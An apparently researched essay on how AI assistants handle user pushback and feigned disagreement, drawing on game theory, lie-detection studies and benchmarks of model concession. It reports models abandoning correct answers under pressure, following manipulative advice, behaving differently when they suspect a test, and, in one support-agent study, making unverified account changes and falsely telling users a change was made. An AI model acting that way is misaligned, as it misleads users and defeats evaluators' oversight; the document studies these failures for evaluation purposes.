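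Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and they had misjudged how hard gaming was. The method suits spam because spammers who remove a malicious link to avoid detection also defeat the purpose of their message, but a user who feigns disagreement gives up nothing comparable. Even with robust methods, overall accuracy falls as gaming increases, according to the review of this work in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026).

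Hardt and colleagues do not think keeping the rule secret is a reliable alternative, because people can often work out a rule from the decisions it produces. Users of an assistant can do this by trying different objections and seeing which ones change its answer.

### Committing to a rule in advance

The receiver in a cheap-talk game decides what to do only after hearing the message. A developer can instead commit an assistant to a response rule before any user arrives. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) shows how much a well-chosen rule can achieve when speakers can choose which evidence to present but cannot fake it.

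In one example, a speaker has two scores between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener should accept the speaker's request if the scores add up to at least 1, but the speaker can show only one of them. If the listener accepts any score above 1/2, all the deserving speakers succeed, but so do many whose other score is too low, and the listener makes a mistake a quarter of the time. Raising the threshold to 2/3 reduces the error rate to a sixth, the lowest possible, although the listener then rejects some deserving speakers.

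The listener is right to refuse a speaker who shows a 0.6, even after seeing the score. Speakers show their better score, so the other one must be between 0 and 0.6, and its chance of reaching the 0.4 needed is only one in three. A listener is exploitable if they treat the chosen score as a random one, which would put that chance at 60 per cent. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, in general, committing to an optimal rule doesn't require the listener to act against the evidence later.

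A rule can also restrict which evidence counts. In another example, five facts each have an even chance of supporting the speaker, and the listener should agree if at least three do. The speaker can present only two. A listener who agrees whenever shown two supporting facts is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases. If the listener puts the facts in a fixed order and agrees only if the two are next to each other, the number falls to 5, because the speaker has less freedom to pick convenient facts.

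Other models by the same economists let speakers lie. In Glazer and Rubinstein's (2004) *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, the speaker can claim anything, but the listener can check one of two facts. Checking one at random often helps, because the speaker can't tell which lie would be safe. Glazer and Rubinstein's (2012) *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* comes closer to feigned disagreement. The listener announces a set of conditions, and the speaker tries to satisfy them with a description that may be false.

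A user who says only "That's wrong" gives the assistant no evidence to check and makes no choice of evidence that the assistant could restrict. Committing in advance to a policy can make the assistant's response predictable, but it can't add information the message lacks.

### Averages, medians and exaggeration

Splitting the difference gives users another reason to misreport what they think. Suppose an assistant has a credence of 0.9 and asks a user for hers, intending to adopt the average. Her credence is 0.5, and she wants the assistant to share it. An honest answer would move the assistant to 0.7. By exaggerating her sincere disagreement and reporting 0.1, she can move it to 0.5, which is twice as far.

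Averages over larger groups have the same weakness. Five users estimate that a repair will take 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 days, and the assistant reports the mean, 6. The user who said 8 can get the assistant to report 8 by saying 18. If the assistant reports the median, or middle figure, the answer stays at 6 however much she exaggerates. She could change the median only by giving a figure below 6, which would move it further from the 8 she wants.

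In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) studies votes in which each person names a favourite outcome and likes other outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction. He shows that the median has a central place among voting methods that give nobody a reason to misstate their favourite.

With a single user, there are only two figures and no middle one, so the assistant needs a rule for choosing between them. It could always keep its own figure, which ignores the user, or always take the user's, which concedes every time. It could also take the median of its own figure of 0.9, the user's figure, and a fixed figure such as 0.7. The result would always be between 0.7 and 0.9, and the user would have no reason to exaggerate. But anyone who wanted 0.7 could get it by asking for 0.7 or anything lower.

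Taking the median gives people a reason to be honest about what they want, which may differ from what they believe. A student who wants an A can honestly say so, and the assistant learns nothing about how good her essay is. In a larger group, if three of five users want the same false answer, they will get it, and on an anonymous service all three could be the same person.

### Fooled, uncertain or stubborn

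The calibrated assistant is rational even though pretenders often fool it. In 450 of the 1,000 conversations, a pretender objects to a right answer and lowers the assistant's credence in it, but only by 0.06. Information from the other users more than makes up for this. The assistant's average credence rises slightly on the 900 right answers, from 0.900 to 0.906, and falls to 0.85 on the 100 wrong ones. The credulous assistant's average falls to 0.72 even on right answers. An assistant would have to ignore everything it couldn't check to make sure that no pretender ever misled it.

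The objection that nobody knows how many users are insincere is harder to answer. The next table compares three policies by their average squared error, where the error is the gap between the assistant's credence in an answer and the truth (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Lower figures are better.

| Policy | All users sincere | Half sincere | None sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats everyone as sincere | 0.055 | 0.152 | 0.250 |
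| Assumes half are sincere | 0.076 | 0.085 | 0.094 |
| Never moves | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

Each policy does best in one column. A developer who thought the three populations equally likely and wanted the lowest average error would assume that half the users were sincere. One who wanted the lowest error in the worst case would choose the policy of never moving. With these figures, assuming that half are sincere looks better, since its error is at most 0.004 higher than that of never moving and up to 0.014 lower. The choice would be harder if a wrong concession were dangerous, because squared error does not measure the harm a concession could do.

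The proportion of sincere users may also depend on which policy the developer chooses. Suppose a company studies the logs of an assistant that never changes its answers when users disagree. Its users have had little to gain from faking disagreement, so nearly all their objections are sincere. The logs therefore seem to support making the assistant trust its users, but once it does, they have a reason to fake disagreement.

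One way to judge a series of decisions is to compare it with the best fixed rule for the behaviour that actually occurred. Another is Stackelberg regret, as *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) calls it, which allows for the fact that people would have behaved differently under a different rule. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2019) proves that in the worst cases, doing well by either standard can mean doing badly by the other. The paper studies simple classifiers, not conversations, but a developer who relies on old logs faces the same problem.

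An assistant that never changes its credence passes the average-credence test, since its credence is 0.9 before and after every conversation. Although nobody can exploit it with free messages, it also can't be corrected, so passing the test is not enough to make a policy good. Ignoring bare objections raises the error only slightly if half the users are pretending (from 0.085 to 0.090), but more if they are all sincere (from 0.055 to 0.090). Ignoring the remark about the minus sign would be much harder to justify.

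Models can also drift towards their own opinions without pressure from users. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper. They checked whether a model's starting credence predicted how that credence would change, which it shouldn't if the model is rational. When the models reasoned step by step, higher starting credences went with larger increases in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. In forecasting, where the researchers could check the outcomes, a stronger tendency to do this went with less accurate predictions.

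These models are old, and the study did not test how they respond to pushback. But an assistant could show a similar bias with its users. Suppose its credence in an answer stays at 0.9 when a user objects but rises to 0.99 when a user says nothing. If half its users were sincere, its average credence would rise from 0.90 to 0.94, because it would count silence as evidence for its answers without counting objections as evidence against them.

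## Can an assistant tell feigned disagreement from sincere disagreement?

If an assistant could recognise people who feign disagreement, it wouldn't have to estimate how common they are. It could ignore their unsupported objections and give full weight to everyone else's. Psychologists have tested a similar ability in people for decades, usually by asking them to judge whether a stranger is lying.

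Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 reports on lie-detection experiments, covering 24,483 judges without special training or equipment. On average, the judges were right 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would have scored about 50. They correctly classified 61 per cent of the true statements and 47 per cent of the lies. Judges did about as well with transcripts as with sound recordings, and worse with silent video, so having only text, as an assistant often does, was not much of a handicap.

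Suppose 20 per cent of the objections an assistant receives are feigned, and it flags suspicious ones as accurately as these judges would. Out of 1,000 objections, it flags 94 of the 200 feigned ones and 312 of the 800 sincere ones. A flagged objection therefore has a 23 per cent chance of being feigned, compared with 18 per cent for an unflagged one.

The flag makes almost no difference to what the assistant should believe. If the assistant has a credence of 0.9 in its answer and its sincere users are equally reliable, an objection should lower its credence to 0.58 without the flag. With the flag, its credence should fall to 0.59 if the objection is flagged and 0.57 if it is not. The judges would also classify only 58 per cent of these objections correctly, whereas an assistant that assumed everyone was sincere would classify 80 per cent correctly.

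*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) considers two explanations for such poor results: people may look for the wrong signs of lying, or there may be few good signs to find. Later researchers have taken its findings to favour the second explanation. If that explanation is right, an assistant is in a worse position than the judges were, because a message like "That's wrong" contains hardly any signs.

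Bond and DePaulo also found that people seem more deceptive when they have a strong motive to be believed. A frightened patient who really disagrees with the assistant may therefore seem less sincere than someone who contradicts it for fun.

### Can software do better?

Trained classifiers do better than people. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 models built to distinguish true statements from false ones. Average accuracy was 74.4 per cent when half the statements were false. If 20 per cent of objections were feigned, and a classifier were 74.4 per cent accurate on both feigned and sincere objections, only 42 per cent of the objections it flagged would be feigned.

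Even this is probably optimistic for an assistant. About 40 per cent of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed were about fake reviews, which contain much more text than a bare objection. Only one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. Classifiers were less accurate on a new dataset than on held-back parts of the original one, and large language models brought no improvement. When 90 per cent of the statements were of one kind, classifiers averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy, but always guessing the more common kind would have scored 90 per cent.

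Training a classifier to detect feigned disagreement would require many objections reliably labeled as sincere or feigned, and chat logs can't provide those labels. Developers could pay people to object to answers they accept, but these people might write differently from customers who feign disagreement to get a refund. Insincere users could also adapt, since Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* that rewording a statement can fool this kind of classifier.

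The assistant could instead judge sincerity itself, without special training. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash in 12 studies using recordings of people who were lying or telling the truth. When people described their feelings about friends, the model was right 57.7 per cent of the time and judged 71.7 per cent of the statements true. When people denied cheating in an interview, it judged more than three-quarters of them to be lying. In one set of interviews, on which people score over 70 per cent, its accuracy fell to 15.9 per cent when the sample contained a realistic proportion of liars.

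Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, reports that in one of these experiments the model recognised 85.8 per cent of lies but only 19.5 per cent of truths. A flag from such a model would be even less informative than one from a human judge, because the model would flag most people, whether or not they were lying.

| Who or what flags the objections | Feigned objections flagged | Sincere objections flagged | Chance that a flagged objection is feigned |
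|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 47% | 39% | 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, in that experiment | 86% | 81% | 21% |
| Average trained classifier | 74% | 26% | 42% |
| A detector that is right 99% of the time | 99% | 1% | 96% |

*The table assumes that 20 per cent of objections are feigned and that each method works as well on objections as on the statements in the studies.*

Newer models still can't reliably detect lies. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave 700 statements, half of them lies, to four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each prompt described one of seven theories of deception, and in half the trials the models could also consult passages from the theory's main publications. The models were right in 54.6 per cent of 39,200 judgments, about the same rate as people, and access to the passages didn't help.

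The choice of theory barely affected accuracy, which ranged from 50.9 to 58.8 per cent, but it strongly affected how often the models judged statements true. They judged 32 per cent of the statements true when given a theory that liars avoid details anyone could check, and 88 per cent when given truth-default theory, the view that people are mostly honest and mostly believe one another. A developer who adds advice about spotting liars to an assistant's instructions may therefore make it more or less suspicious without making it better at detecting lies.

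The signs that models use to detect lying may also work poorly for objections. According to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), model judges tend to treat specific details as a sign of truth and vagueness as a sign of lying, and they misjudge honest people who are vague. An assistant that judges this way could doubt a sincere user who just types "That's wrong" and believe a pretender who invents a clinical trial with a year and a sample size.

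### Working out motives

Listeners usually have more evidence than the wording. The theory of epistemic vigilance, which the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues set out in 2010, concerns how people decide what to accept from others. A vigilant listener assesses both the content of a message and its source. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that assessing the source means judging whether speakers know what they are talking about and whether they mean well. These judgments roughly match the two conditions philosophers combine in the word "peer".

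Wu and colleagues use a Bayesian model of the second part. It assumes that a speaker cares to some extent about the listener and to some extent about herself:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

The number λ is 1 for a completely selfless speaker and 0 for a completely selfish one. The speaker tends to choose the message that would bring the highest joint reward if the listener took it literally. (Formally, the probability of a message is proportional to exp(β × expected joint reward), where β measures how reliably the speaker picks the best option.) The real listener then uses Bayes' rule to infer the truth from the message, averaging over whatever she doesn't know about the speaker's motives.

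Suppose a shop's assistant refuses a refund but has a credence of 0.5 that the customer's claim is valid. The customer can object or give up, and she expects an objection to succeed. The shop gains 1 from paying a valid claim and loses 1 from paying an invalid one, while the customer gains 1 from any refund. With β set to 2, a selfless customer objects 88 per cent of the time if her claim is valid and 12 per cent if it isn't, so her objection should raise the assistant's credence to 0.88. A selfish customer objects 88 per cent of the time whether or not her claim is valid, so her objection should leave the assistant's credence at 0.5.

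If the customer gives equal weight to the shop's interests and her own, the credence should rise to 0.64. If the refund is worth three times as much to her, it should rise only to 0.53. The assistant can therefore learn something from what is at stake for the customer, even if it can't tell directly whether she is sincere. Knowing the stakes doesn't help much with the journalist who says that Jane Austen wrote *Middlemarch*, because she gains nothing from either answer.

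### Stated incentives and ordinary text

Wu and colleagues tested whether language models reason about motives in roughly this way. In their first experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated how many more blue than yellow circles were in a noisy picture. Each model then saw another player's number, either as deliberate advice or as an answer the model had secretly observed. Both models moved further towards secretly observed answers than towards advice, as people do. They also gave the other player more weight when cooperating with that player than when competing.

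In the second experiment, the researchers told each model the speaker's motives. A stranger, neighbour, friend or lover recommended a financial, property or medical option, and stood to gain $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the listener accepted. The researchers asked each model how much it trusted the speaker, how attractive the payment was and how good it now thought the option was. They then checked whether the third answer matched what the Bayesian model predicted from the first two.

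The match was usually close, with correlations of 0.91 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for Llama 3.3-70B, 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, where 1 would be a perfect match. Models that wrote out long reasoning before answering did worse, with o1 and o3-mini scoring about 0.7 and DeepSeek-R1 scoring 0.33. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received one.

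In the third experiment, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B were given transcripts of 300 real advertisements from YouTube videos, but no information about what the channels were paid or how trustworthy they were. The correlations fell below 0.2, and some were close to zero. Reminding the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the highest correlation to 0.31. The models also did better on shorter transcripts, which suggests that irrelevant material distracted them.

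These are old models, and the correlations show only whether their judgments were consistent with one another. A model could score highly while being wrong about who was trustworthy. Still, the contrast is relevant to assistants because businesses can state some incentives in advance. For example, a business could tell its refund assistant that customers gain money if it gives in. The assistant would then know to be more careful with refund claims than with recipes, but not which customers are pretending.

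A later paper, *Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), applies the same approach to teaching. It starts from the idea that a teacher may choose a message to help a student learn, so a listener who looks only for selfish motives will misunderstand it. An assistant could make this mistake with the teacher who pretends that a step in a correct proof is invalid. The paper describes prompting models to consider a tutor's aims, and reports a correlation of 0.94 with its own Bayesian model.

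That result is hard to trust. The paper lists 30 correlations for ten other models judging advice from language tutors, and all 30 match the ones Wu and colleagues reported for product recommendations to three decimal places. New measurements on a different task would not produce the same numbers, so the paper provides no independent evidence that models can infer motives.

### Judging advisers by their advice

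Models may follow advice even when they can detect that it is bad. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 24 tasks, such as finding a safe download among dangerous websites, choosing the best offer while avoiding scams, and picking the code change that fixes a security flaw. GPT-5 played an adviser that had the right answer and a hidden goal of either helping or misleading the models. The models were told only that an outside adviser was making suggestions.

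The models solved about 71 per cent of the tasks on their own. Good advice raised this to 91 per cent, and bad advice lowered it by about 41 percentage points. Models that did well alone were not reliably better at resisting bad advice. When the researchers asked the models to rate the recommended actions from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), bad advice averaged −0.47 and good advice 0.54. The models had much of the information they needed to reject the bad advice, but often failed to use it.

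Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. A warning that the advice might be manipulative raised success under bad advice by 18 points. The other remedy was a program that queried the model three times in separate contexts: to identify the action the adviser wanted, to rate that action without seeing the adviser's arguments, and to choose an action independently. The program then updated a trust score for the adviser. For example, a rating of −0.5 would lower a trust score of 0.5 to 0.44. When the adviser and the model disagreed, the program followed the adviser only if the trust score was higher than the program's estimate of the model's ability.

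This raised success under bad advice by 36 points, most of the way back to its original level. But both remedies also made the models discount honest advice. When the advice was good, the program lowered success by 17 points and the warning lowered it by 16.

The program would be a poor test of sincerity because it treats bad advice as a sign of bad intentions, so an honest adviser who makes mistakes loses trust just as a saboteur does. That may be fine for deciding whether to follow advice, but not for deciding whether a user is pretending. The program also comes close to breaching Independence, since an assistant that has worked out 408 will rate a user's 418 as a bad answer and trust the user less for it. Asking the model again in a separate context helps only if the second attempt doesn't repeat the first one's mistake.

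### When a model suspects a test

Testing is a special case because an assistant can recognize it from the conversation as a whole, without detecting a lie in any particular sentence. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes the model telling an evaluator that it thought it was being tested. An assistant might suspect a test if, for example, a user contradicts every answer or describes a medical emergency in oddly tidy paragraphs.

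If an assistant correctly recognises a test in which most objections are feigned, it has good reason to give bare objections less weight. Standing firmer in tests than in ordinary conversations may therefore be rational updating rather than an attempt to fool the evaluator. But this difference in behaviour makes the test a poor guide to how the assistant treats ordinary users.

Suppose an assistant abandons a correct answer 10 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 40 per cent of the time when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 80 per cent of real tests and 5 per cent of ordinary conversations. The evaluator will find that it abandons correct answers 16 per cent of the time, but with ordinary users it will do so 38.5 per cent of the time.

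The error could also go the other way. A model playing a doctor might agree to an unnecessary scan because it suspects there is no patient to harm. A researcher can't tell in which direction a simulation is misleading without knowing what the model would do if it believed the patient was real.

When a model mentions that it suspects a test, the evaluator can at least analyse that conversation separately. Excluding all such conversations doesn't solve the problem, because the model may have suspected a test in others without saying so. Asking the model not to mention its suspicions would make things worse, since the evaluator would lose a warning and the model might behave no differently.

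### Accusing the sincere or humouring the pretender

An assistant can mistake a sincere user for a pretender, or wrongly respond to a pretender's objection as if it were sincere. Responding that way doesn't have to mean conceding, because sincere users can be wrong too.

A false accusation can be hurtful. Bond and DePaulo point out that calling a statement a lie implies that the speaker is a liar, and that students rated being a liar the least desirable of 555 personality traits. The National Communication Association notes that people could hardly communicate without presuming honesty, although this means that nearly everyone gets fooled occasionally.

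How sure an assistant should be before accusing a user of feigning disagreement depends on how bad a false accusation is compared with humouring a pretender. If a false accusation is three times as bad, the assistant should be more than 75 per cent sure. In the earlier example, a flag as accurate as a human judge would justify only 23 per cent confidence, so an accusation would make sense only if humouring a pretender were more than three times as bad as accusing a sincere user. With the average trained classifier, humouring a pretender would still have to be about 1.4 times as bad.

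Humouring someone who feigns disagreement about *Middlemarch* does almost no harm if the assistant keeps its answer. In a dispute over a refund, it may cost the shop money, and in one over opioids, it could lead to a death. But disbelieving a patient who is in severe pain can also do serious harm, so high stakes don't automatically justify suspicion.

A business could ask a person to review suspicious cases, but it is unclear how much this would help. In an experiment by von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, some people judged statements without help, while others had access to predictions from a lie-detection algorithm. Benke, in *AI Increases Lie Accusations, Changing How We Trust and Detect Deception*, reports that the technology led to more accusations. By contrast, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people often overrule an AI system that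 is confident someone is lying. According to PsyPost, involving humans made decisions worse when the system was highly accurate. The researchers suggest that people overestimate their ability to spot lies and worry about the social consequences of a false accusation.

An assistant can also give an objection less weight without telling the user that it suspects insincerity. This avoids insulting the user but makes mistakes harder to correct. A user who hears "I think you're testing me" can deny it and explain what is wrong with the answer, but a user who isn't told may never find out why the objection made so little difference. An assistant that used a classifier with 74.4 per cent accuracy would wrongly discount about a quarter of its sincere users' objections.

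## How do current models respond to feigned pushback?

Most of what researchers know about how language models handle pushback comes from experiments with feigned objections. In a typical experiment, a program asks a model a question, then responds to its answer with a scripted message saying that it is wrong. Researchers usually report a concession rate, which is how often the model switches to the answer the script urges.

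Early results were poor. In 2024, Philippe Laban and colleagues found that models reversed about 46 per cent of their answers after a simple "are you sure?", according to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026). But a figure like this doesn't show whether the models gave way more readily when their original answers were wrong.

### Why a concession rate misleads

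A selective model might concede to 80 per cent of users who are right and 20 per cent of users who are wrong, while a compliant model concedes to 99 per cent and 97 per cent respectively. The compliant model would score higher on a benchmark that tested only users who are right. If the benchmark tested only users who are wrong, the selective model would score higher, but no higher than a model that conceded to 20 per cent of all users, right or wrong.

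A concession rate combines how well a model distinguishes right users from wrong ones with how readily it concedes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. It assumes that the model concedes when its confidence that the user is right passes a threshold. It also assumes that this confidence varies between objections, following one bell curve when users are wrong and another of the same width when they are right.

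Sensitivity, or d' (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. It measures how much more readily the model concedes to users who are right. Response bias, or c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. A negative c means that the model concedes easily, and a positive c that it is reluctant. If H is the share of right users the model concedes to, and F the share of wrong users, then:

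d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. The selective model therefore has a d' of about 1.7 and a c of 0. For the compliant model, z(0.99) is 2.33 and z(0.97) is 1.88, which gives a d' of about 0.4 and a c of about −2.1. The model that concedes to 20 per cent of all users has a d' of 0 because it doesn't distinguish between users who are right and users who are wrong.

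High sensitivity does not guarantee good results. Suppose each model's first answers are right 90 per cent of the time, and users challenge all of them, naming the correct answer whenever the model has missed it. The compliant model ends up right only 13 per cent of the time and the selective model 80 per cent, still below the 90 per cent it would have scored by ignoring every challenge. The selective model would benefit from users who object this often only if it had a higher threshold for changing its answers.

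### Seven models, right and wrong users

The most informative test of this kind is in *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), for which Basta, Haghighi and colleagues ran about 23,000 conversations with seven models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral. They put about 1,860 questions on law, health, business, computing, science and mathematics to each model four times, and kept only those it answered the same way every time. For each model, they then chose up to 150 questions it got right and up to 150 it got wrong.

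The scripted user urged a particular wrong answer when the model was right, and used the same words to urge the correct answer when the model was wrong. The user simply disagreed ("That's wrong. Please change your answer to..."), claimed expertise, cited a textbook, or repeated "No, the answer is...". None of the messages gave an argument. The user repeated the same objection up to five times, but sent at most three messages of the other kinds, each more forceful than the last. In a control condition, the user only asked the model to double-check its answer.

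The textbooks were real when the user was right and fictitious when the user was wrong. The models couldn't open either.

| Model | Plain disagreement: concedes to wrong / right users | d' | c | Citation: concedes to wrong / right users | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3% / 40% | 1.63 | 1.08 | 14% / 70% | 1.58 | 0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% / 46% | 1.64 | 0.92 | 14% / 67% | 1.50 | 0.32 |
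| Ministral 3 14B | 53% / 83% | 0.89 | −0.51 | 78% / 86% | 0.32 | −0.93 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 56% / 84% | 0.85 | −0.56 | 81% / 91% | 0.44 | −1.08 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74% / 90% | 0.62 | −0.95 | 74% / 86% | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% / 79% | 0.68 | −0.47 | 97% / 93% | −0.45 | −1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% / 99% | – | – | 96% / 98% | – | – |

*Results from Basta and colleagues. Plain disagreement includes conversations in which the user also stated an identity, such as being a manager. Llama conceded too often for d' and c to be reliable.*

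Only the two GPT-6 models were good at distinguishing users who were right from users who were wrong. Under each of the four kinds of pressure, they conceded to at most 25 per cent of wrong users, while Llama conceded to at least 96 per cent. Llama gave up only 4 per cent of its right answers when the user asked it to double-check, so a general tendency to change its answers doesn't explain its concessions. Size didn't reliably predict how often a model conceded, since Llama, with 70 billion parameters, conceded more often than a Ministral model with 3 billion.

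The GPT-6 models achieved this partly by being hard to correct. When the user simply disagreed, they kept more than half of their wrong answers, even though the user had named the right one. This caution can still help. If GPT-6 Luna Pro began with 90 per cent of its answers right and the user simply disagreed with all of them under the same conditions as before, its accuracy would rise to about 91 per cent, while DeepSeek's would fall to 48 per cent.

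A high d' here shows that a model is good at recognising a correct answer when someone suggests it, not that it can recognise an honest user. Right and wrong users sent the same kinds of message without giving reasons, so a model could tell them apart mainly by reconsidering the question with the suggested answer in mind, though it might also have recognised a real textbook.

The two sets of questions are also hard to compare, because those a model gets wrong are likely to be harder for it. The model may fail to recognise the right answer for the same reason it missed that answer at first.

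### Citations, force and repetition

Five of the seven models conceded more readily when the user cited a textbook than when the user simply disagreed. The effect was largest for DeepSeek, which went from giving up about half of its right answers to giving up nearly all of them. Citing a textbook also lowered the sensitivity (d') of DeepSeek and all three Ministral models. DeepSeek's d' fell below zero, but not by enough to show that it really favoured wrong users.

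Giving a citation some extra weight can be rational if most people who cite a textbook have read it. But the models had no evidence for the citation beyond the user's word, and the scripted user never reported what the book said.

Stronger wording made much less difference. Four people rated how much pressure each message put on the recipient, from a mild "I disagree with that" to claims such as being "one of the recognised authorities on this subject". Each extra point of pressure raised the odds of a concession by about 30 per cent for Ministral 14B, but nearly halved them for the GPT-6 models. The results were inconclusive for the other four models.

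The GPT-6 models were most likely to concede when the user kept repeating the same objection. GPT-6 Luna conceded to 25 per cent of wrong users who did this and 83 per cent of right ones, compared with 4 and 46 per cent for plain disagreement. Repetition made the model more willing to concede (c fell from 0.92 to −0.13) but no better at telling who was right (d' went from 1.64 to 1.61). The repeating user had up to five turns instead of three, so part of the difference may come from having more chances.

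The user's objections grew more forceful, but in 55 of 56 combinations of model, type of pressure and set of questions, a model that had not yet conceded was most likely to do so after the first objection.

A larger test of climate knowledge found something similar. UNESCO and University College London presented their report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, which covers up to 33 models and 13 languages, at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026 (Global Issues, *AI gets climate science right*, 2026). When users kept challenging correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, and about eight in ten concessions came at the first sign of disagreement (Das, *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, 2026).

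All fifteen models tested eventually gave up correct answers under pushback, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026). They can't have given up every correct answer, because their accuracy would then have fallen much further. Euronews' *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026) puts the models' accuracy in English at about 90 per cent. A model that started at 90 per cent and lost 31 to 35 percentage points would have given up between 34 and 39 per cent of its right answers.

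That is a serious weakness in an assistant that people consult about climate science. But these figures cover only users who were wrong, so they can't show whether the models would accept a genuine correction as quickly.

### Giving up an answer and breaking a rule

In a second study of 10,080 conversations, Basta and colleagues tested whether models that give up right answers also take actions they shouldn't. Each model played a customer-support agent for an invented company. It was allowed to change the email address on an account only if a system message confirmed the user's verification code. The user then pressed for the change by claiming authority, citing a source, saying that others agreed, or repeating the request.

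Five models never made the change without valid verification, in 960 attempts each, and they carried out at least 98 per cent of the verified requests. One of them, Llama, had given up nearly all of its right answers in the first study. DeepSeek and Ministral 14B also gave up right answers easily but never broke the rule.

The most likely reason is that the system message specified what the models should rely on when deciding whether to change the address, so the user's claims of expertise didn't matter. In the first study, the models had no such message and had to decide for themselves how much the user's word was worth. Rules that leave room for judgment may protect a model less. The models that played doctors in SycoEval-EM had medical guidelines in their instructions but still gave in to about a third of the simulated patients' requests.

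The two smallest models did worse. Ministral 3B changed the address without valid verification in 58 of the 672 conversations that met the researchers' checks. The user had claimed authority in 45 of these, and such claims worked 36 per cent of the time. Ministral 8B rarely made an unauthorised change, but it refused half the verified requests. In a fifth of the verified conversations, it falsely told the user that it had changed the address.

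How often a model concedes on answers is therefore a poor guide to what it will do when it controls something of value. But the results for actions are just as narrow, because every conversation used the same type of account request.

### Is it easier to mislead a model than to correct it?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) compared the two directions in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, using groups of simulated peers instead of a single user. A model answered a multiple-choice question, saw answers without reasons from six peers with names such as Mary and Jack, and then answered again. In one condition, all six peers chose the right answer, and in another, all six chose the same wrong one. In the mixed condition, three chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one.

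| Model | Right answers abandoned: mixed peers → all wrong | Wrong answers corrected: mixed peers → all right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% → 96% | 56% → 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18% → 80% | 44% → 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% → 61% | 24% → 40% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11% → 18% | 3% → 5% |
| All four | 16% → 63% | 33% → 52% |

Overall, the share of right answers that the models abandoned rose by 47 percentage points when their peers were unanimously wrong, but the share of wrong answers that they corrected rose by only 19 points when their peers were unanimously right. Qu and colleagues suggest that an answer without an explanation may be enough to create doubt but not enough to help a model solve a problem it got wrong. They also note that the questions the models missed at first were probably harder.

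Part of the asymmetry comes from the baseline, in which mixed peers gave the right answer three votes and no wrong answer more than one. Compared with that baseline, unanimous right peers add three votes for the right answer, whereas unanimous wrong peers remove all three and add five for a single wrong answer. The second change is larger, so its larger effect is unsurprising.

The overall figures also hide big differences between the models. Qwen almost always followed a unanimous group, whether the group was right or wrong. Gemma was rarely swayed by others, and was less likely to accept a correction than to be misled by the group. These are small models that were already old in 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about newer ones.

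Following six unanimous peers would usually be rational if they were sincere and worked independently. Suppose each peer is right 70 per cent of the time on questions with four options, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. The six are then 117,649 times more likely to all choose a particular answer if it is right than if it is wrong. A model that assumes the peers are sincere and independent should therefore nearly always switch to their answer. Switching was often a mistake in the experiment, but only because the researchers chose the peers' answers.

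### When the model was unsure to begin with

Conciliationism expects people to change their minds more easily when they were less confident to start with. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested whether the same is true of seven models, including GPT-5.4. They asked each model the same medical, economics or business question 50 or 100 times and measured how much its answers varied, using a quantity called entropy:

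entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of attempts in which the model chose a given answer, and the sum covers all the answers. The entropy is 0 if the model always chooses the same answer, and 1 if it splits its choices equally between two answers.

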